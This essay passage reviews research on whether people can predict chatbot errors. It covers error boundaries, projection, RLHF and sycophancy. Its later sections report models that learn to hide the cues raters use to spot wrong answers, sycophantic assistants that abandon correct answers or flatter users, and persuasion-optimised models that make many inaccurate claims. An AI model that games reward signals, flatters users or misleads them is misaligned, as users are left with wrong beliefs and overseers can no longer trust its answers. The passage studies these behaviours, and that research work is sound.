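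Humbler students gave the two pseudoscientific conversations lower credibility ratings, with correlations of −0.39 and −0.46. The correlation was close to zero for the accurate conversation (−0.04), so they were not simply more suspicious of everything. But they were no better at recognising AI involvement, which 62% of all students did. Students who thought AI was involved found the conversation about as credible (4.1 on average) as those who thought both speakers were human (4.2).

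The study is small, and the researchers call the evidence for humility's selective effect suggestive. Because AI wrote every conversation, a student who always suspected AI would have been right without being able to tell AI text from human text. The study therefore can't show whether humble people are good at telling the two apart. It does show that students could correctly suspect that AI wrote a conversation and still find it no less believable, even though two of the three conversations were pseudoscience.

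## Predicting where a model will fail from its earlier answers

The subject of a question sometimes signals that the answer may be wrong, even when the answer's wording doesn't. If a chatbot has usually been right about recipes and often wrong about local law, a user who has noticed this knows to check its answers about local law, however fluent they are. The tenant could then use the subject of her question to decide whether to check the answer.

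### Which patterns of error people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Users form their own idea of this boundary from experience, and where that idea is mistaken, they accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

The researchers used a game to find out which boundaries people can learn. Online workers had to decide whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. They earned 4 cents when they accepted correct advice and lost 16 cents when they accepted wrong advice. They could instead press a button to get the correct answer, but they earned nothing for doing so. They couldn't learn to spot defects themselves, so the only way to earn money was to learn when Marvin was wrong.

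In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to reject Marvin's advice on those, but then lost more on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, she had worked out that the colour didn't matter and made few further mistakes.

Workers earned less when the boundary was more complicated, for example when Marvin was wrong about both small circles and red squares. They also did worse when the objects had more features. But they struggled most when Marvin's errors were inconsistent. Workers still improved when Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects in one group, provided it was always right about the rest. When it was wrong about 85% of the group and 15% of everything else, they hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in any round.

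That last boundary was still informative. If a quarter of the objects belonged to the error-prone group, group membership would separate Marvin's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.80. Workers may have failed to learn the boundary partly because they had little to gain from it. They earned an average of only 1 cent by accepting Marvin's advice outside the group, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there. However, Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

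A boundary can also seem inconsistent because users can't see what it depends on. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about deposits only in cities that have changed their rules since its developer collected the training data. The pattern is simple, but a tenant who doesn't know which cities those are would find the errors unpredictable.

### What people infer from a single answer

Marvin judged only one kind of object, but people can ask a chatbot about anything. Nobody can check its answers on every subject, so users have to guess where it will be right from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe these guesses with a "human generalization function", which gives how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

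Researchers used an online survey to measure how people predict a language model's performance from its earlier answers. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

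For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They didn't use an answer about a television sitcom, for instance, to judge ability at arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. A small language model, BERT, learned to predict from the text of the two questions whether people would revise their estimates, with an AUROC of 0.81, so people generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT predicted that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

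Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models. A model scored well if people would expect its right answers to be right and its wrong answers to be wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). When the researchers weighted errors heavily enough to represent a user who relies on a model only if she is 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca highest (0.392). They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

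The reversal does appear in their figures, but it is very small. With so much weight on errors, the score almost entirely measures how far people doubt a model's wrong answers. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 63% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. GPT-4's advantage with equal weights may also have little to do with people's judgment. Someone who gave every answer the same 62% chance of being right would score about 0.56 on a model that was right three quarters of the time and 0.46 on one that was right a third of the time.

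So the scores provide little evidence that people could tell which questions any of the eight models would get wrong. One earlier answer, often on an unrelated subject, may not have given them enough information. But even answers to closely related questions could mislead people. Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several players had swapped places, then got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. Seeing the first answer had made survey participants more confident that Llama 2 would get the second puzzle right.

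### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People seem to assume that AI struggles with whatever people struggle with. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They gave 414 problems from international school mathematics tests to ChatGPT 3.5 and a sample of people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard.

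Other participants then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about 3 points and of a person's by between 6 and 7. They also raised their opinion of ChatGPT more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered it more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one. This reasoning misled them because ChatGPT's errors had no relation to how hard people found the problems. It makes sense with a human pupil, because someone who can do calculus can usually add.

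Projection can also make people treat competence as all or nothing. A user who thinks of ability as a single quantity will expect an AI that beats people at hard problems to beat them at easy ones too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

To test whether experience corrects this, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 problems to either an AI or a person. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. After each choice, participants learned whether their pick had solved the problem. At the end, they chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

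Some participants used an AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others used one presented as a "black box". In the black-box group, 73% ended with the best policy and 15% delegated everything to the AI, compared with 55% and 34% in the Morgan group. A less human-like presentation may therefore help people learn where an AI is weak.

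However, these results come from only 117 people. In a larger sample of 309, participants also gave every problem to the black box less often, but they did not choose the best policy more often. The researchers think many of those participants misjudged which problems people found easy, because the instructions did not label the problems as grade-school or high-school level.

Participants also saw too few results to learn the whole policy from experience. By a power calculation like the earlier ones, they would need about 17 results each from the AI and from people to notice that the AI was better at hard problems. They would need more than 200 each to notice that people were better at easy problems, and they saw only 30 easy problems in total. Their choices on easy problems must have depended largely on what they already expected. The black-box description lowered expectations of the AI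 from the start, but differences in those expectations did not fully explain why fewer people delegated every problem to the black-box AI.

Projection can also lead people to reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that matches questions to parenting advice that people have checked. When two users asked which car seat to buy, one got advice on where to install it and the other got advice on baby food brands. Both answers were useless, but parents lost more trust after seeing mistakes like the second. Of the parents who had seen such mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen more understandable mistakes. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and its strange mistakes were not evidence that its other advice was bad.

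The same reaction appears with AI that detects people in images. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants lowered their ratings by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see.

### Whether errors fall where people expect them

How hard people find a question can sometimes help them predict whether a model will fail it. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text editing. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people they expected to fail it.

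All the models made more mistakes on questions that people would expect to be harder. This seems to conflict with the results for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics, but the questions here covered a much wider range of difficulty. The addition problems, for example, used numbers with one to a hundred digits. Knowing how hard people find a question may therefore help predict a model's mistakes when questions range from very easy to very hard, but help little in predicting which problems in a school test it will fail.

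The models were not fully reliable even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right in any of the five tasks, after allowing for guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. It was almost perfect on easy science questions, but this was an exception. A user who asked the models only easy questions would have avoided many errors but would still have needed to check the answers.

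Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails when a user writes "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =". Newer models were less sensitive to phrasing overall, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. Newer models were also less likely to decline a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, so users lost a clear sign that a question was beyond the model's abilities.

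These models are now old, so their particular mistakes are mostly of historical interest. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of similar failures in OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but the examples don't show how common the failures were. People's habit of projection may outlast any model's mistakes. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' predictions of the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. However, that experiment concerned choices rather than correct answers.

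### Teaching people a model's weaknesses

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how well an AI performs on different groups of cases, so that users don't have to discover its weaknesses themselves. In a similar 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues used a program to find groups of questions that an AI often got wrong and describe each group in words, then taught people the descriptions. The training improved people's accuracy when an AI helped them classify images, but not when GPT-3.5 helped them answer multiple-choice questions.

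Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, 2025) investigated why teaching people GPT-3.5's error patterns had failed. They first checked whether there were any patterns worth teaching, meaning ones that cover a large share of the model's errors without including too many right answers. They counted a topic as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of the questions on it wrong.

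On 4,900 school mathematics problems, five topics met this standard for GPT-3.5 and together covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one topic met it for GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of its errors, so a user who knew that topic would have no warning of the rest. Even if GPT-4o had been wrong about every problem in the topic, a warning based on it would have an AUROC of at most 0.56. The same limit for GPT-3.5's five topics is 0.69. The researchers left out one topic with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis, so these figures may understate how much users could have been taught.

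The program that Mozannar and colleagues used was also poor at describing such patterns. Giving GPT-4o a list of a model's wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better. Mozannar and colleagues also measured success by people's own answers, which may not improve even if people learn when to doubt the model.

Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the people got better at predicting when it would fail. The average improvement was large compared with the differences between people, and those without a graduate-level background in computer science improved most.

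Participants saw the same 20 questions both times, so the study did not test whether the skill transfers to new questions. It also had no comparison group that answered twice without any teaching. The results by subject area suggest that transfer could be difficult. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The researchers think participants applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit, which can mislead people even when the descriptions are correct.

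Participants also became much better at judging questions that matched none of the weaknesses they had learned. They may have concluded that they could trust the model on anything outside the list. That conclusion is reasonable when the list covers most of a model's errors, but it would be dangerous with a list as incomplete as the one for GPT-4o.

### What happens after an update

An update can make an AI more accurate and still make users wrong about where it fails. Bansal and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of theirs, people and an AI sometimes did worse together after an update that improved the AI's performance on its own, because the updated AI made new errors in cases where users had learned to trust it.

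Marvin's rewards illustrate this. Suppose the old version is wrong about all 20 small circles in a batch of 100 objects and right about the other 80. A worker who has learned this accepts its advice only on the 80 and earns 320 cents. An update fixes the small circles but makes Marvin wrong about ten large squares, so it is right about 90 objects. If she keeps to her old rule, she earns 280 cents from 70 correct recommendations and loses 160 on the squares, for a total of 120. Once she has learned the new boundary, she can earn 360.

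She would notice the new errors quickly because the game charged her for each one. A chatbot user who has stopped checking answers on a subject might not notice them for a long time. She might also never find out that an update had fixed an old weakness, because she no longer asks about it. In the model of learning that Dreyfuss and Raux use, someone who believes an AI is bad at everything, and so never uses it, likewise sees no results that could change her mind.

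Developers can reduce the harm by training a new version to avoid errors on cases the old one got right, as Bansal and colleagues recommend. This would preserve what users had learned about where to trust the system, though it might reduce overall accuracy somewhat.

### Learning alone or from someone else's tests

These experiments give some reason to think people can learn when an AI is reliable if its errors follow broad, stable patterns. People learned that Marvin failed on small circles, and many learned to give an AI only the hard mathematics problems. GPT-3.5's errors also followed real patterns, so uneven performance is not necessarily random.

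But an ordinary user would probably take too long to find such patterns alone. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of questions wrong in general but a third wrong on one topic. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a user would need to check about 45 answers on that topic and 45 on others. At 45 answers per topic, she would have to check more than 2,000 to cover the 49 mathematics topics that Stringham and colleagues examined.

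A developer or an independent tester with an answer key could do this much faster and repeat it for each new version. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a method that automates part of the work. GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, and a program groups failures that have similar questions and similar errors. The method then compares these failures with similar questions that the model answered correctly, which helps locate the edge of each group. Published lists of weaknesses could therefore keep up with updates better than personal experience can.

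Such warnings would be less useful for narrow failures. A warning about football puzzles would have covered both Llama 2's right answer and its wrong one. A more precise warning might separate them, but users would need to remember many such warnings and recognise when each applied. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggests that this problem may grow as models improve, because the remaining errors may be spread thinly over many topics. Two models are too few to establish a trend, however, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that there is still little research on how different patterns of error affect the people who work with AI.

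## Training that rewards answers people find convincing

An update can change what a model's errors look like as well as where they occur. Developers train conversational systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. Training tends to remove whatever makes an answer look wrong to the raters, because it lowers the score, but the resulting answer may still be wrong. A cue that users have learned to read may therefore fail the stability test because raters also used it to spot wrong answers.

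### How approval shapes a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The feedback is people's ratings of answers, which can be wrong about whether an answer is correct. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and usually fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. People then see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Asking them about every answer during training would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their choices. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

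In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time would approve it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but they train on the reward model's scores, which imitate that person's approval.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Fifteen of the wrong answers and five of the right ones have a visible flaw, such as a contradiction, and raters reject every answer that has it. Training could raise approval by correcting the 15 wrong answers that have the flaw. It could also raise approval by teaching the model to avoid contradicting itself, so that only two wrong answers and one right one still have the flaw, but all 20 wrong answers are still wrong.

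| | Before training | Errors corrected | Flaw hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Answers raters approve | 80 | 95 | 97 |
| Share of answers without the flaw that are wrong | 6% | 5% | 19% |

A developer looking only at approval would see almost the same improvement in both cases. A user who had learned to accept every answer without the flaw would be about as safe as before in the first case, but in the second she would accept 18 wrong answers instead of 5. The flaw's AUROC would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.54. Clues to AI authorship such as "delve" also fade, but missing one does not necessarily lead a reader to believe something false.

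### What happened to raters' judgment

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. In a reading task, a model was given a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In a programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 engineering and computer science students for the second. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions, written by the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

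The reading task used two reward models. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

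| | Change in approval | Raters' judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that actual accuracy hardly improved in any of the three, and fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the later errors were harder to spot.

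Users might well learn to spot some of the cues that disappeared after RLHF. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Such contradictions were the clearest sign of error in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the programming model stopped writing certain lines that raters knew were likely to crash. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests. Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

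### A later check of the experiment

The reading results now look much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut the passages so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answer to roughly 87% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

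When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but it may not explain the rest of the original result. They reran only the version with the general reward and used no human raters, so they did not directly test whether the corrected model would mislead people.

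Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that many developers cut long texts and that real raters have no time to check long sources either. This fairly describes some raters, but it does not make the experiment a test of well-run training. The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code also cut short about 30% of the programming problems, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Still, the result comes from ten students and one small model, which was rewarded for passing two easy tests.

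The experiment therefore shows that training on a poor reward can remove the cues raters depend on, but it doesn't show how often commercial training does this. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Other evidence suggests that training can increase approval while making answers less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but on a marketplace benchmark it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

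### Training a model to agree

A model can also win approval by agreeing with its user. Researchers call this sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

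To find out whether people's preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train preference models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

probability that people prefer answer A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ converts the total into a probability. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

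When a user stated a misconception, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with it above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the most difficult misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this preference model, while using it to choose the best of several answers reduced other kinds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in the preference data carries over into the reward and then into behaviour.

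Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so RLHF cannot be the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so at least sometimes. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

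This makes one promising cue, whether a model abandons its answer when questioned, less useful for judging how sure it was. If the tenant writes "Isn't it 30 days?" and the chatbot agrees, she has learned little about how confident it was in its first answer.

### Whether users notice agreement

Users can correct for a chatbot's tendency to agree with them only if they notice it. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticized researchers for measuring sycophancy without studying how people perceive it, but several later studies have examined this.

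Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. All four scored 53% or 54% on neutral knowledge questions, but their accuracy diverged when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The "objective" assistant, instructed to put accuracy before agreement, was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6%, a mildly sycophantic version 44.7%, and a strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

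The researchers then had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of these assistants. Participants gave the objective assistant an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary model, although the strongly sycophantic one would have abandoned nearly any correct answer under pressure.

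These participants discussed matters of opinion, each talked to only one assistant, and nobody told them how it had done on the factual questions, so they were not knowingly choosing wrong answers. The objective assistant may also have lost approval because of its tone rather than its disagreement. But the ratings show that a pleasant conversation did not alert people to how easily the assistant would give in on factual questions.

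People who know that chatbots can be sycophantic can still miss it when it affects their own work. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had novices solve technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Participants who noticed a difference tended to put it down to the task or to how they had phrased their questions, and they did not notice when sycophancy had made them rely on the chatbot too much. Yet when asked about chatbots in general, 12 participants described ones that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. Some said they treated an overly agreeable tone as a warning of made-up content.

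In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants called the AI objective or unbiased in 7% of their comments on sycophantic answers and 8% of their comments on other answers. People can better distinguish sycophantic AIs from others when researchers ask them directly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, used participants' perceptions to confirm that its sycophantic and neutral AIs behaved as intended.

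Some users have devised good tests of their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed stock praise such as "Absolutely phenomenal question", asked about writing whose quality they already knew, or pretended that somebody else was asking. Researchers use a method similar to the last one. In Naveed and Fain's tests, among comparisons with a clear winner, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 80% when the user claimed to have written the text and in 95% when the user claimed to like it. When the user denied writing it, the figure was 46%, close to the 50% expected if the claim made no difference. A user who wants a frank opinion of her own letter can therefore say that someone else wrote it.

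Stock praise is a less dependable sign, because a developer can remove it without making the model less willing to agree. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Subtler agreement would presumably have attracted fewer complaints. Users also can't see some information about sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used a model's internal states to separate three hypothesised kinds of sycophancy perfectly, but a classifier that read only the text identified the right kind 57.8% of the time.

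### Persuasion by quantity of facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which an AI model's explicit goal was to persuade. Most of the 76,977 British adults who took part discussed political issues with one of 19 such models. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion, on a 100-point scale, between these people and others who had no such conversation. Maynard cites the study as evidence that AI messages persuade better than human ones, but it mainly compared AI conversations with no persuasion and with written messages that were also from AI.

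One method used a reward model trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that the reward model predicted would shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9. Telling models to use facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

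Both methods increased the number of factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims became less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, checkers rated 62% of claims as accurate when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the open models.

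The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

Users who want to know whether everything a model told them is true have good reason to be suspicious of a conversation dense with factual claims. In the most persuasive conditions, models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims in a typical conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one across all conditions.

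Density can show a reader that she needs to check a conversation's claims, but it is much less help in deciding which ones. Suppose she sees equal numbers of claims from the two kinds of conversation and doubts those from the dense kind. Her AUROC for separating true claims from false ones would be only about 0.60, and if she rejected every claim from the dense conversations, she would reject more than two true claims for each false one.

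Distrusting dense answers may not work reliably outside these experiments. The models were arguing for political positions, whereas a chatbot may give the tenant many facts because her question needs them. Larger models that had received the same conversational training were both more persuasive and more accurate, so persuasiveness and error do not always rise together. People would also have to reverse their habit of finding denser arguments more convincing. If raters learned to mark down dense answers, training on their ratings could shorten answers without making the remaining claims more accurate.

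### Training a model to sound as sure as it is

Training can also make wording more informative if the reward depends on how well expressed confidence fits the facts. One simple rule is

reward = 1 − (g − c)²

where g is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence the answer expresses, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it always sounds certain, it earns an average of 0.60. If it always expresses 60% confidence, it earns 0.76. If it can also tell that half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 30% chance, and says so, it earns 0.85. The rule rewards calibration, and it rewards discrimination on top of that. A rater who simply prefers confident answers would favour the first model.

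Unlike this rule, the faithful uncertainty that Yona and colleagues recommend can be rewarded without an answer key, because the model's stated confidence only has to match how consistent its own answers are. A developer could ask the model the same question ten times and reward "probably" if six or seven of the answers agree.

Some early results are encouraging. Yona and colleagues cite work from 2025 on getting models to express their uncertainty faithfully. Eikema and colleagues used fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues used prompts, and Ji and colleagues adjusted the models' internal states. Yona and colleagues also report that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models, even though they make up more facts. In 2026, CoRA's training made one small model's wording clearly more informative than training on correctness alone did, but barely changed another's. Teaching models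 to admit mistakes has worked less well. In a 2025 study by Joglekar and colleagues, models learned to confess to deliberate rule-breaking but not to factual errors, perhaps because they had no internal sign that those answers were wrong.

A developer cannot simply add hedges to the training examples. If an example teaches a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it does know, the model learns to express doubt it doesn't have, so the right examples change whenever the model's knowledge does. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Those hedges would sound modest, but a user could have guessed as much from the obscurity of her question. Later training can also undo what the model learned. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models become more overconfident during the standard training that follows pretraining.

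Developers have mixed incentives to make this effort. Users may prefer decisive answers and see hedging as incompetence, an objection that Yona and colleagues take seriously. The low ratings for the objective assistant also suggest this, although that assistant differed in more than its expressed confidence. A user would also have to check many answers before she could tell which chatbot's hedges were informative. Until then, the honest chatbot might just seem less capable.

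Hedging, however, lets a developer keep useful answers that a stricter system would have to withhold. It doesn't have to be intrusive, because a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code instead of qualifying a whole reply. Perhaps the strongest commercial reason is that a system that searches the web or uses other tools works more efficiently if it can detect when its own knowledge is insufficient. Developers therefore have reason to improve this ability even if users never ask for it. But a system could use its uncertainty to decide when to search and still word its final answer with complete confidence. The tenant would benefit from the better searches but still not know when they had failed.
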